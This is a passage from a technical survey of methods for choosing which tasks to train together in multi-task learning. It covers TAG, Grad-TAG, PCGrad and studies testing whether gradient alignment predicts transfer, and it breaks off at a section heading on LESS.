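Averaging pairwise scores, as TAG does, assumes that a partner has the same effect on a task whichever other tasks are in the group. A small example shows how this can fail. Let the trunk be a single weight $\theta$, and let each task have the training loss $\tfrac12(\theta - t)^2$, with $t = 0$ for task A, 3 for B and −1 for C. Suppose A has so few training examples that its training loss is misleading, and $\theta = 1$ works best on A's unseen data. Training on the summed losses brings $\theta$ to the average of the tasks' values of $t$.

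| Tasks trained together | Final $\theta$ | A's loss on unseen data |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| A and C | −0.5 | 1.125 |
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.056 |

Training A with C alone more than doubles A's loss, but A does best when trained with both B and C, because B moves the weight too far and C moves it back. The average over the two pairs is 0.625, which wrongly suggests that A should train alone rather than with both. Higher-order affinity is the general name for measures of how tasks affect one another in groups of three or more.

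### Training every pair

The pairwise method that Fifty and colleagues compared with TAG comes from *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-Task Learning?* (Standley et al., 2020). It predicts a task's performance in a larger group by averaging the task's results from the trained pairs. Training every pair takes 10 networks for five tasks, 36 for nine and 4,950 for 100. The method trains each pair to the end instead of predicting the outcome from gradients, so it needs no assumption about how far the weights move, but it relies on effects in pairs carrying over to larger groups.

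Ayman and colleagues tested that assumption on four datasets: exam scores from 139 schools, the binding of peptides to 35 molecules, landmine detection in 29 fields, and symptom scores for 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. Each school, molecule, field or patient is a task with its own data. For the molecules, the average gain over pairs of tasks explained 40% of the variation in how much groups gained from joint training. A predictor trained on the same average explained 43%. On the other datasets, even the trained predictor explained only 22% for Parkinson's, 9% for schools and 2% for landmines.

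### Predicting gains from properties of the tasks

Ayman and colleagues then looked for other properties that predict the gain. For pairs, useful ones included the distance between the two tasks' training examples, the variance of their targets and the shape of each task's learning curve when it trains alone. For larger groups, the average pairwise gain was among the best predictors despite its limits. They combined such properties in a small neural network that predicts a group's gain, and used it to speed up a random search:

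1. Train networks for a random sample of groupings (between 65 and 230, depending on the dataset), fit the predictor to the measured gains, and start from one of the best groupings.
2. Move one randomly chosen task to a different group.
3. Predict the total loss of the new grouping. If it is lower than the current loss, train networks for the changed groups. If not, usually discard the change, but train anyway with a small probability, initially 10%.
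4. Keep the new grouping if its measured loss is lower. Occasionally keep it even if the loss is higher, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Refit the predictor every five rounds.

The predictor saves time whenever it rejects a change. In one example from the schools dataset, training two groups of 13 and 15 tasks took over three minutes, while training and querying the predictor took about 22 seconds. Like the pairwise method, this search makes no assumption about how far the weights move, because it measures the loss of every grouping it keeps. But it relies on the sampled groups being a good guide to groups it has not tried.

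The table shows the total loss on each dataset, where lower is better.

| Method | Schools | Molecules | Landmines | Parkinson's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each task alone | 86.49 | 18.66 | 5.56 | 281.50 |
| All tasks together | 116.29 | 18.44 | 5.63 | 276.13 |
| Random search | 91.05 | 16.85 | 5.17 | 254.85 |
| Search with the predictor | 78.70 | 15.09 | 4.90 | 233.87 |
| Best grouping from clustering | 76.86 | 14.87 | 4.78 | 232.28 |
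| Best partner for each task | 75.71 | 13.60 | 5.08 | 240.91 |

The predictor clearly improves on a random search that trains at least as many networks. The paper also claims that the method significantly outperforms the best groupings from standard clustering algorithms, but in its own results those groupings have a lower loss on all four datasets. The comparison favours clustering somewhat, because Ayman and colleagues picked the best of more than a hundred groupings after training them all. For the schools and molecules, giving each task its best single partner worked better still, though finding that partner requires training every pair.

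### Estimating many trainings from one network

Grad-TAG, a method from Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, avoids most of this training. It measures affinity between tasks in groups of a realistic size. Draw $m$ random groups $S_1, \dots, S_m$, all of the same size, and let $f(S_k, i)$ be the test result for task $i$ after joint training on $S_k$. The affinity between $i$ and $j$ is the average result for $i$ over the $n_{ij}$ groups that contain both:

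$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_{k:\ i,j \in S_k} f(S_k, i)$$

With 100 tasks and 2,000 groups of ten, each pair appears together in about 18 groups. The score then reflects how $j$ affects $i$ when eight other tasks are trained with them, which training the pair alone cannot measure. But each pair still gets only one average score, so if C helps A only when B is present, as in the example, the score combines groups that include B with groups that don't.

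Training 2,000 networks would defeat the purpose, so Grad-TAG trains one network on all the tasks and estimates what further training on each group would do to it. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the joint network. If training on group $S$ moves the weights by $u$, the output for example $x_p$ changes by about $g_p \cdot u$, where $g_p$ is the gradient of the output at $\theta^*$. For yes-or-no labels $y_p = \pm 1$, the best move for the group's $n_S$ examples minimises

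$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{p=1}^{n_S} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y_p\,[\,f_{\theta^*}(x_p) + g_p \cdot u\,]\big)\Big)$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression with the gradients as its inputs, and it takes far less computation than training a network. Because $g_p$ is the gradient of the output rather than the loss, it doesn't vanish when the network has solved a task. To save more time, Li and colleagues compress each gradient with a random projection, in one case from 683,370 numbers to 200. They can also repeat the procedure with several joint networks and average the estimates.

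### How far the linear approximation reaches

Lookahead affinity describes a single step, whereas Grad-TAG uses the gradients at $\theta^*$ to predict the result of a whole training run. This works only if the run ends close enough to $\theta^*$ for the outputs to change almost linearly. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned joint networks on random groups, 94% of the networks moved by less than 10% of the length of $\theta^*$. At a distance of 10%, the squared error of the linear approximation was 3.4% of the squared output for a network that classifies nodes in a graph, and about 0.5% or less for the language models BERT and T5.

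These percentages may make the approximation look better than it is, because they compare the error with the size of the output rather than the change in the output. If training on a group changes the output only slightly, predicting no change would also give a small error.

Li and colleagues also prove that the training loss of the estimated weights exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most $2\delta + 4GD\varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is the average error of the linear approximation, $G$ bounds the length of the gradients, $D$ bounds how far the weights can move, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from compression. For $p$ weights compressed to $d$ numbers, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log p / d}$. With the values above, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.26 even if the constant is only 1. That makes the last term about $GD$, which is roughly the largest change in output that the linear model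 allows. The bound is therefore too loose to be much use, and the evidence for Grad-TAG is its measured accuracy.

On a graph of YouTube users with 100 tasks, each of which was to predict who belongs to one community, estimates from five joint networks differed from the affinities from full training by about 16% of their size (2.7% as a ratio of squared distances) and needed about 33 times less computation. The order of the partners matters more for grouping, and the estimates matched it well, with a rank correlation of 0.96, or 0.91 with a single joint network. On a larger graph with 500 tasks, estimating all the pairwise affinities took 112 GPU hours, while full training would have taken over 8,000.

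Grad-TAG then divides the tasks into $k$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with the highest average density:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|C_c|} \sum_{i,j \in C_c} T_{ij}$$

Finding the optimal grouping is NP-hard, so the method lets tasks belong partly to several groups, solves this easier problem, and rounds the solution to whole memberships.

### Grouping instructions for a language model

Li and colleagues also applied Grad-TAG to fine-tuning T5-Base, a language model much smaller than current ones. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They took data from two benchmarks, RTE and WiC. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For each benchmark, they took ten instructions from an existing collection, generated 90 more automatically,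 and treated each of the 100 as a task.

| Method | RTE accuracy (%) | WiC accuracy (%) | GPU hours on RTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each instruction alone | 79.44 | 68.93 | 19.4 |
| TAG | 76.97 | 67.85 | 309.6 |
| Averaged pairs | 78.06 | 67.97 | 307.6 |
| BoostMTL | 80.92 | 69.89 | 186.2 |
| Grad-TAG, one joint network | 80.43 | 69.45 | 3.5 |
| Grad-TAG, five joint networks | 80.96 | 70.02 | 17.5 |

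BoostMTL, an earlier method, measures higher-order affinity by training on sampled groups. Grad-TAG matched its accuracy in about a tenth of the time. Grouping by TAG or by averaged pairs produced worse models than training on each instruction separately. TAG's groups also did worse than separate networks on all four graph datasets, and groups from averaged pairs did worse on three.

With five tasks, TAG ran more than eleven times faster than the pairwise method, but with 100 tasks the two methods took equally long. Each measurement at that size requires 100 trial steps and 10,000 affinities, so measuring less often would save time.

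The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings in time. On RTE, Grad-TAG with five joint networks beat separate training by 1.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of its results across random seeds was 1.6 points. The 100 tasks were also different ways of asking the same question about the same data, so the experiment gives little evidence about how to group skills as different as translation and arithmetic.

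### Regrouping during training

The methods so far fix the groups and then train a network for each. Jeong and Yoon's selective updates instead regroup the tasks within a single network. Each task starts in its own group. After each group's step on a batch, the method records how every task's loss has changed. For later batches, it puts two tasks in the same group if their recorded effects on each other are both positive, and in different groups if either effect is negative.

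Individual measurements are noisy, so Jeong and Yoon keep a running average in which each new measurement has a weight of 0.1%. They therefore assume that one-step effects change slowly over about a thousand measurements. They don't need to assume anything about the network's final state, because they keep measuring as the network changes.

The recorded effects are approximate because each step trains a whole group of tasks at once. If tasks A, B and C share a group and their joint step raises C's loss, the method records a negative effect on C from both A and B, although only one of them may be responsible. It will then separate C from both, and C can rejoin the harmless task only if later measurements turn positive.

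With a large vision transformer, eleven Taskonomy tasks formed 1.8 groups on average, so each batch needed about 1.8 forward and backward passes. Methods that modify every task's gradient, such as Yu and colleagues', need eleven backward passes. On NYUD-v2, the network trained with regrouping performed 2.6% worse on average than single-task networks, compared with 6.5% worse for ordinary joint training. On PASCAL-Context, it performed 6.2% worse, compared with 9.1% for joint training.

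### Deciding which tasks share a branch

Tasks can also share the early layers of a network and separate later. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation* (Gangwar, Rangi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pretrained vision network fixed and adapts it to new tasks with small LoRA modules. All tasks use the same modules in the early layers, and progressively smaller groups of tasks share modules towards the output.

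To form the groups, Gangwar and colleagues first train only the task heads. They then compare the tasks' gradients for the pretrained trunk, using one example from each task at a time:

$$\text{sim}(t, t') = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\frac{g}{|g| + |g'|},\ \frac{g'}{|g| + |g'|}\right)\right]$$

The division is entry by entry, and $|g|$ is the list of absolute values. The division also keeps the similarity the same when ReLU units are rescaled, because a rescaling that triples a weight's derivative for both tasks also triples the denominator for that weight. In the earlier two-unit example, rescaling changed the gradients from $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and raised their cosine from 0 to 0.8. After the division, both pairs become $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, with a cosine of 0. Like all averages of single-example cosines, the measure still has a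 noise problem, because a task whose gradients point in different directions on different examples will look unlike every other task.

In the experiments, every task has its own modules in the last stage of the network. The method then works back towards the input, merging the groups whose union gives the highest total similarity. Gradients determine which tasks share a branch, but Gangwar and colleagues choose the number of groups at each stage by hand. They measure similarity before adapting the trunk, so they assume that tasks with similar gradients at the pretrained weights remain suited to sharing a branch throughout fine-tuning.

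On PASCAL, branching improved average performance by 3.97% over fully fine-tuned single-task networks, compared with 3.36% for separate LoRA modules for each task and 1.36% for modules shared by all tasks, with 5.29 million trainable weights in each case. When Gangwar and colleagues swapped two tasks to create less similar groups, the improvement from branching fell to 3.14%. Branching therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over full sharing even with the worse groups. On NYUD-v2, swapping depth estimation and surface normal estimation lowered performance from 0.12% to 0.90% below the single-task networks. These are single swaps, so they don't show how the chosen groups compare with the average alternative.

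Branching also takes more computation at prediction time than full sharing. On PASCAL, the branched network needed about 50 billion multiply-add operations to make all four predictions, compared with 21 billion for a fully shared network and 74 billion for separate networks.

### Which method to use

The best way to choose groups depends mainly on the number of tasks and how many networks one can train beforehand. The limits below are rough.

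| Tasks | Training budget for choosing groups | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | Up to 63 networks | Train every group and compare the results |
| 7 to 15 | About 20 to 100 networks | Train every pair, then train the most promising larger groups to check them |
| 7 to 15 | One joint network | Use TAG or the gradient cosine |
| Dozens | Hundreds of small networks | Search with a predictor |
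| 100 or more | One to five joint networks | Use Grad-TAG |
| Any number, with one network to deploy | No separate training | Use selective updates, or branch a pretrained network |

Fine-tuning the joint network on a few random groups is a useful check before relying on Grad-TAG. If the weights move by much more than 10%, or the estimated results rank the groups differently from the measured ones, the linear approximation is not good enough for those tasks.

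The choice of method and the number of networks also depend on whether the tasks share inputs. Selective updates, as published, need labels for every task on each batch. Pairwise training, the predictor, Grad-TAG and the similarity measure for branching all work when each task has its own data. With shared inputs, putting more tasks in one network saves computation, because one pass through the trunk serves several predictions. When each task has its own inputs, every input needs its own pass however the tasks are grouped. Extra networks then mainly add storage, so there is less reason to put a task in a group that doesn't improve its accuracy.

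## Checking whether alignment predicts benefit from joint training

Testing whether gradient alignment is a good guide to which tasks to combine requires training some of the combinations and comparing their performance with their alignment scores. Several research groups have done this and mostly found that alignment is not a good guide.

### From the next step to the finished network

Gradient agreement predicts the effect of a small step almost by definition. Predicting the final training loss is harder because the agreement has to last while the weights change. Predicting test performance is harder still, since a network can reach a lower training loss without doing better on unseen data.

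Mueller and colleagues found that training loss and test performance often come apart. They studied six sets of tasks:

- the FashionMNIST halves described earlier
- three collections of small greyscale images (digits, clothing and letters)
- CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each
- the 40 CelebA attributes
- the two Cityscapes tasks
- eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark

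They searched over nine learning rates and six batch sizes, chose the best combination on validation data, and trained with three random seeds. In five of the six settings, they compared joint and single-task networks at equal training loss instead of at the end of training. Where joint training significantly affected a task's test performance, the difference appeared early, in some cases when the training loss was more than a million times its final value. Joint networks generally finished with a higher training loss than single-task networks, but some did better on test data.

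Mueller and colleagues then looked at three properties that earlier research had linked to poor generalisation in single-task networks. These were sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise after a small change to the weights; how much the gradient varies between examples; and the Fisher information early in training, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to its weights. None of them explained which tasks gained from joint training. On FashionMNIST, joint training improved or matched all three properties whether the partner was the helpful second half or its scrambled version. On CIFAR-100, every task ended in a sharper region, although significant transfer ranged from −8.8 percentage points for fruit and vegetables to +3.9 for large herbivores.

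### Setting up a fair comparison

A study that tests a score against transfer can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the network, the tasks and the score in advance, and compute the score without using the test data.
2. Train each task alone and with each partner or group. Give every setting the same number of trials to find its learning rate, batch size and loss weights, and choose among them on validation data.
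3. Retrain the best settings with several random seeds. A task's transfer is the difference between its average test results.
4. Correlate transfer with the score, first across the partners of each target task and then across all pairs.
5. Compare the partner with the highest score with the best partner, and with one chosen at random.

Unequal tuning can reverse the measured sign of transfer. Suppose a task trained alone reaches 80% accuracy with default settings and 84% after tuning, while joint training reaches 83% in both cases. Joint training then scores 3 points above the untuned single-task baseline but 1 point below the tuned one.

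The number of seeds limits the correlation that even a perfect score could achieve. Let $\sigma_T$ be the spread of true transfer across pairs, $\sigma_s$ the spread of results between seeds, and $n$ the number of seeds per setting. Measured transfer is a difference between two averages, so its noise has variance $2\sigma_s^2/n$. The highest correlation one can expect is then

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_s^2/n}}$$

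If both spreads are one percentage point, the limit is 0.58 with one seed, 0.77 with three and 0.85 with five. A weak correlation from a single run per pair is therefore only weak evidence against a score.

The two correlations in step 4 have different uses. A high correlation across one target's partners means that the score can help in choosing a partner for that target. This correlation doesn't show whether joint training is worthwhile at all, because judging that requires scores that are comparable between targets.

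### Partners with more and less conflict

Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of conflict directly. They trained each of three target tasks from CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen partners, in networks with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. At each epoch they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, averaged over 200 batches.

Lower cosines went with greater sharpness, more variable gradients and higher early Fisher information. But the cosines had very little correlation with accuracy on test images. The target "Fish" had its best accuracy with the partners that gave the lowest cosine, although all three properties were worse than with the other sets of partners.

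This result has a weakness. The summed gradient includes the target's own gradient, so the cosine between the two depends on the number of tasks. For orthogonal gradients of equal length, this cosine falls from 0.71 with 2 tasks to 0.22 with 20, even though no two tasks conflict. "Fish" may have done best with the least aligned partners, or with many partners. Comparing sets of equal size would separate the two explanations. The number of tasks could also explain the link between low cosines and worse optimisation.

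The stage of training at which the cosine is measured may also matter. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Royer and colleagues, which found that conflict late in training was unrelated to generalisation, but conflict at the start was partially correlated with transfer. This fits Mueller and colleagues' own finding that the effect of joint training on test performance appears early.

### Predicting the gains of pairs

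Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *It's a Match!*, tested six scores on the five Taskonomy tasks that Fifty and colleagues had used for TAG. They trained each task alone and with each of the other four, which gave 20 measured gains, one for each ordered pair. They calculated each score's correlation with the gains. The table shows the results for the gradient cosine, the lookahead affinity and label injection. Label injection, which Azorin and colleagues introduced, measures how much a task improves when its network receives the partner's correct label as an extra input.

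| Target task | Gradient cosine | Lookahead affinity | Label injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelling objects | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Finding keypoints | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.95 |
| Detecting edges | −0.37 | −0.66 | 0.90 |
| Estimating depth | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Surface normals | −0.19 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| All 20 ordered pairs | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

Across all pairs, neither gradient score had any predictive value. Some results for single targets look better, but each is based on only four partners. With four points, a correlation must exceed about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and of the ten gradient results, only the lookahead affinity for depth does. The cosine was somewhat better at ranking partners than at predicting the size of the gains. Its average rank correlation was 0.4, compared with 0.27 for the lookahead affinity.

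The raw cosines were all positive but small, between 0.004 and 0.084. By the usual definition, no pair conflicted on average, yet 12 of the 20 gains were negative. Edge detection had its highest cosine with keypoint detection, but training with that task raised its test loss by about 9% compared with training alone, while training with surface normals lowered it by 44%.

The gains were also highly asymmetric. Surface normals greatly helped edge detection but gained only about 2% from it, and a cosine gives both directions the same value. The best possible symmetric score, the average of the two gains in each pair, has a correlation of 0.69 with the individual published gains, so no cosine could have done better. Asymmetry therefore explains some of the cosine's failure, but not why its correlation was below 0.69. It also does not explain why the lookahead affinity failed, since that score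 can differ by direction.

The cosine picked the best partner for one of the five targets and the lookahead affinity for none, although the affinity's pick for depth was only 0.1 points short of the best. Picking at random would be right for 1.25 targets on average. Label injection was right for four, but it requires training $n^2$ single-task networks for $n$ tasks. In this benchmark, where a pair's network was twice as large as a single-task network, that takes as much computation as training every task alone and every pair. Label injection may help explain why tasks benefit each other, but it saves no computation over measuring the gains directly.

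The benchmark falls short of the fair comparison above in several ways. Azorin and colleagues used untuned default settings and reported no repeated seeds. Each pair's network had twice the capacity of a single-task network, so its gains include the effect of extra capacity. They also measured the gradient scores only once per epoch, so their averages are noisier than TAG's, which use more frequent measurements. These weaknesses make the correlations uncertain, but they give no reason to think the true correlations are high. TAG itself picked the worst available partner for one CelebA attribute, as we saw earlier.

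Ni, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Aggregating Multiple Skills with Multi-Task Learning Work?*, trained FinBERT, a language model for financial text, on six tasks. Two concerned sentiment, two concerned the meaning of numbers, one involved labelling the roles of words in statements about quantities, and one involved finding causes and effects. Every 2,000 steps, they computed each task's gradient over its whole training set, which avoided most of the noise in the gradients. Tasks that used the same skill, such as the two on sentiment, did not have noticeably more similar gradients than tasks that used different skills.

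Ni and colleagues then removed the role-labelling task. All five remaining tasks did worse, but the average gradient similarity showed no significant increase in conflict. They conclude that gradient similarity is not a good indicator of which tasks to combine. They plotted the cosines over training but did not calculate their correlation with transfer, and they compared skills using a single seed.

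The drops in performance were also small. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.5% for causes and effects and from 87.1% to 85.9% for sentiment classification, but only from 87.5% to 87.4% for classifying numbers. With five seeds per setting, only the drop for causes and effects was more than twice its standard error. Even a good score might therefore have changed little, because there was little transfer to detect.

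The role-labelling task itself scored 69.9 when trained with the others and 72.7 when trained alone, so any help it gave them was not returned. Ni and colleagues suggest that future work use asymmetric measures like the lookahead affinity, but Azorin and colleagues' results suggest that asymmetry alone is not enough to predict benefit from joint training.

Zhang and Cheng's positive results on molecules do not contradict these findings, because their main check compared cosines with correlations between labels, not with transfer.

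### When the cosines are near zero

In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, joint training lowered the share of variance explained from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness. But it improved a third task, predicting whether an alloy can form a glass-like solid. The jointly trained network found 72% of such alloys, compared with 62% for a network trained on that task alone. The average gradient cosine was within 0.002 of zero for all three pairs of tasks, so it cannot explain why two tasks got worse and the third improved.

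The near-zero cosines don't rule out gradient conflict either. Only 560 of the 37,818 training examples had a hardness label. If the batches of 32 were drawn at random from the combined data, they contained about half a hardness example on average, and most batches that had any hardness examples had only one. With so few examples, noise alone could keep the cosine near zero. The within-task baseline would show how large this effect was.

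A small cosine can also matter if one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the resistivity gradient is 50 times as long as the hardness gradient and their cosine is −0.03. If the hardness gradient has length 1, its inner product with the sum is $1 - 50 \times 0.03 = -0.5$, so the joint step raises the hardness loss. Over many steps, the effects of small positive and negative cosines would cancel to first order, but the weights would still move back and forth along directions that affect the hardness loss.

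The paper's abstract gives a different impression by describing the gradient directions as "misaligned by 66–75°". These angles compare the derivatives of two simple formulas, one for each kind of physical law, rather than gradients from the network. In any case, an angle of 66° corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4, which is positive and means the directions partly agree.

The experiment that varied the amount of resistivity data gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the suspected cause. However, reducing the data changes several things at once, including the balance of examples in each batch and the noise in both gradients, so the experiment shows that the amount of resistivity data matters but not how it causes the harm.

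Another experiment in the same paper complicates its claim that the tasks are independent. A hardness head on a frozen trunk that had been trained only on resistivity explained 0.860 of the variance in hardness. A whole network trained on hardness from scratch explained 0.868, which was not a significant difference. The resistivity features were therefore nearly as good as features learned for hardness itself, although the paper concludes that they are of no use for hardness because they gave no improvement. The two tasks may need similar features, or the frozen trunk may have preserved enough information about its 21 inputs for the head to predict hardness. Testing a frozen trunk with random weights would help to decide between these explanations.

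### What PCGrad does to a training step

If gradient conflict causes negative transfer, then removing it during training should improve test performance. PCGrad, the projection method that Yu and colleagues introduced, can serve as such an experiment. When two task gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2$$

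It changes $g_2$ in the same way, using the original $g_1$. With more than two tasks, it goes through the other tasks in random order and repeats the projection for each one whose gradient conflicts. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

For example, let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their inner product is −0.6. PCGrad changes the first gradient to

$$g_1' = (1, 0) + 0.6\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)$$

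which is orthogonal to $g_2$. The second becomes $g_2' = (-0.6, 0.8) + 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$, which is orthogonal to $g_1$. A small step along either new gradient leaves the other task's loss nearly unchanged.

The network takes one step along the sum, however, and here the effect is less impressive. The new gradients add up to $(0.64, 1.28)$, while the original ones add up to $(0.4, 0.8)$. The direction is the same, and PCGrad has only made the step 1.6 times longer. For any two conflicting gradients, collecting the terms gives

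$$g_1' + g_2' = \Big(1 - \frac{\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert}\cos(g_1, g_2)\Big) g_1 + \Big(1 - \frac{\lVert g_1\rVert}{\lVert g_2\rVert}\cos(g_1, g_2)\Big) g_2$$

Both factors are greater than 1 because the cosine is negative. PCGrad is therefore equivalent to weighting each task's loss by an amount that changes from step to step. When the gradients have equal length, the two weights are equal and PCGrad acts like a higher learning rate. When the lengths differ, PCGrad gives more weight to the task with the shorter gradient. With more tasks the formula is more complicated, but the result is still a sum of the original gradients with weights of at least 1.

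PCGrad is most useful when one gradient dominates. In an earlier example, the smile gradient was $(3, 4)$, the mouth gradient was $(-40, -30)$, and the joint step raised the smile loss. PCGrad gives the smile gradient a weight of 10.6 and the mouth gradient a weight of about 1.1. The weighted sum is $(-12.04, 9.52)$, which has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small step lowers both losses.

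Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one PCGrad step achieves a combined loss at least as low as a plain joint step. One condition is that $\cos(g_1, g_2) \le -S_{\text{mag}}(g_1, g_2)$, where $S_{\text{mag}}$ is the magnitude similarity defined earlier. At a cosine of −0.6, this requires one gradient to be at least three times as long as the other.

The theorem also requires a step size of at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the minimum curvature of the combined loss along its own gradient. On a quadratic loss, a plain gradient step of that size overshoots the minimum so far that it does not lower the loss at all. The guarantee therefore covers only cases where the learning rate is already too high for plain training, and lowering it might work just as well. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help in other cases.

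### Does removing conflict beat plain training?

Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad learned faster, needed less data and reached better final performance than earlier approaches. They tested it on image classification, scene understanding and reinforcement learning, where they reported an absolute improvement of more than 30%.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) challenged such results for PCGrad and similar methods. According to Mueller and colleagues, both found that specialised optimisers do not consistently outperform training on a plain sum of the losses. Kurin and colleagues also argue that many of these methods have an effect similar to stopping training early, which can reduce overfitting. If so, a method could improve test results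 even if conflicting gradients were not the problem.

Mueller and colleagues tested PCGrad and two other methods and found that most tasks' test performance did not change significantly compared with plain joint training. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly affected only four of the 20 tasks. All four reached a higher minimum training loss than with plain joint training, although some did better on test data and others did worse. Several tasks showed signs of early stopping, but these had little correlation with which tasks improved. PCGrad therefore did not help the improved tasks reach a lower training loss, which is the usual motivation for removing gradient conflict.

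One reply to this criticism is that Yu and colleagues blame conflict only when it coincides with unequal gradient lengths and sharp curvature, so an experiment in which this rarely happens barely tests their argument. Azorin and colleagues regard optimisers that address gradient conflict as a complement to task grouping, because tasks that train well together may still interfere at some steps. Mueller and colleagues allow that an optimiser could improve on plain joint training for a fixed set of tasks, even if conflict cannot explain why joint training differs from training each task alone.

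Two 2025 studies tested PCGrad and got different results. It made little difference in Li and colleagues' language models. In the alloy study, it raised the explained variance in hardness from 0.761 to 0.855, above the 0.832 of a network trained on hardness alone, but the explained variance in resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. The alloy study doesn't report how much these results varied across seeds.

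The alloy study interprets the improvement as confirmation that conflict was harming hardness, but a change in the balance between the tasks could explain it just as well. PCGrad gives extra weight to tasks with short gradients, so if hardness was such a task, it should gain and resistivity should lose. The choice of fixed weight also had a large effect. Training with a weight of 65 on the hardness loss gave 0.694, while the plain baseline for the PCGrad test, with a weight of 10, gave 0.761. The study compared PCGrad with plain training only at a weight of 10, so a better fixed weight might have closed more of the gap.

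One could test this by recording the weights that PCGrad gives each task, averaging them over training, and then training a new network with those averages as fixed loss weights. Both networks would need the same learning-rate search, since PCGrad also lengthens the steps. If the fixed weights perform as well, the benefit comes from the balance between tasks. If PCGrad still performs better across several seeds, adjusting the weights in response to conflict as it arises matters too.

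## Ruling out labels, data and answer format as the cause of alignment

Gradient alignment is a poor guide to which tasks to combine, but it could still be evidence that two tasks use the same features or mechanism. Gradients can also align because the tasks' answers have the same format, their labels are correlated, their inputs are alike, or the training objective pushes every task in a common direction. We can test each of these explanations by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed.

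### Answer format in language models

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient alignment to choose training data for a language model. Given a few examples of a target ability, it searches a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. It trains small added matrices (LoRA) on a random 5% of the pool and saves four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it takes the cosine between the Adam update that a pool example would produce and the average gradient of the target examples. It selects the 5% of the pool with the highest total cosine across checkpoints. It uses the cosine rather than the inner product because examples with short answers have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

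Models trained on the selected 5% often did better than models trained on the whole pool. Xia and colleagues conclude that the method "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills that the target needs. However, their three targets also differ in answer format. MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, requires a letter. TyDiQA, a set of questions in nine languages, requires a phrase copied from a passage. BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, requires written reasoning followed by an answer. A method that matched only the format would also choose different data for each target, and those data might well raise the scores.

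*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates format from content by asking the same questions in several formats. It uses five benchmarks: general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). It presents each in seven formats, which fall into three classes:

- judging a proposed answer, with True/False or Yes/No
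- choosing among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format

This gives 35 datasets. For example, a mathematics problem whose answer is 109 becomes a true-or-false question about a proposed number, a choice between 109 and three close but wrong answers, or a request to give the answer in a JSON field. The gradients come only from the answer, not the question.

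After the noise correction, the gradients of datasets from different benchmarks had a cosine near 0.4 if their formats belonged to the same class, while those of versions of the same benchmark in different classes had a cosine near 0. These values are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also affected the cosine more than content did at ten checkpoints each of the language models OLMo and Pythia, and in OLMo after each stage of later training.

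Format can dominate the average gradient, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model gives each of the four letters in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.15, leaving 0.4 for all other tokens. The residual is −0.85 for the correct letter, 0.15 for each other letter and 0.4 in total for all other tokens. If each letter is correct equally often, the average residual is −0.1 for each letter and still 0.4 for the other tokens. Training on this average teaches the model to answer with a letter, whether the questions are about history or arithmetic. The correct choice cancels out of the average residual, so content can affect the average gradient only through how the hidden states vary with the correct answer.

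The near-zero result across formats does not rule out alignment between two versions of the same question. *Form Over Content* averages the cosine over all pairs of examples, and with 64 questions in each dataset, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself in another format. If every such pair had a cosine of 0.3 and all others had 0, the uncorrected average would be only about 0.005. The experiment therefore finds no direction common to a whole benchmark across formats, but testing whether individual questions align would require comparing only the matched pairs. The evidence is also limited to five English question-answering benchmarks, and one of the three format classes contains only JSON.

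### What LESS selects

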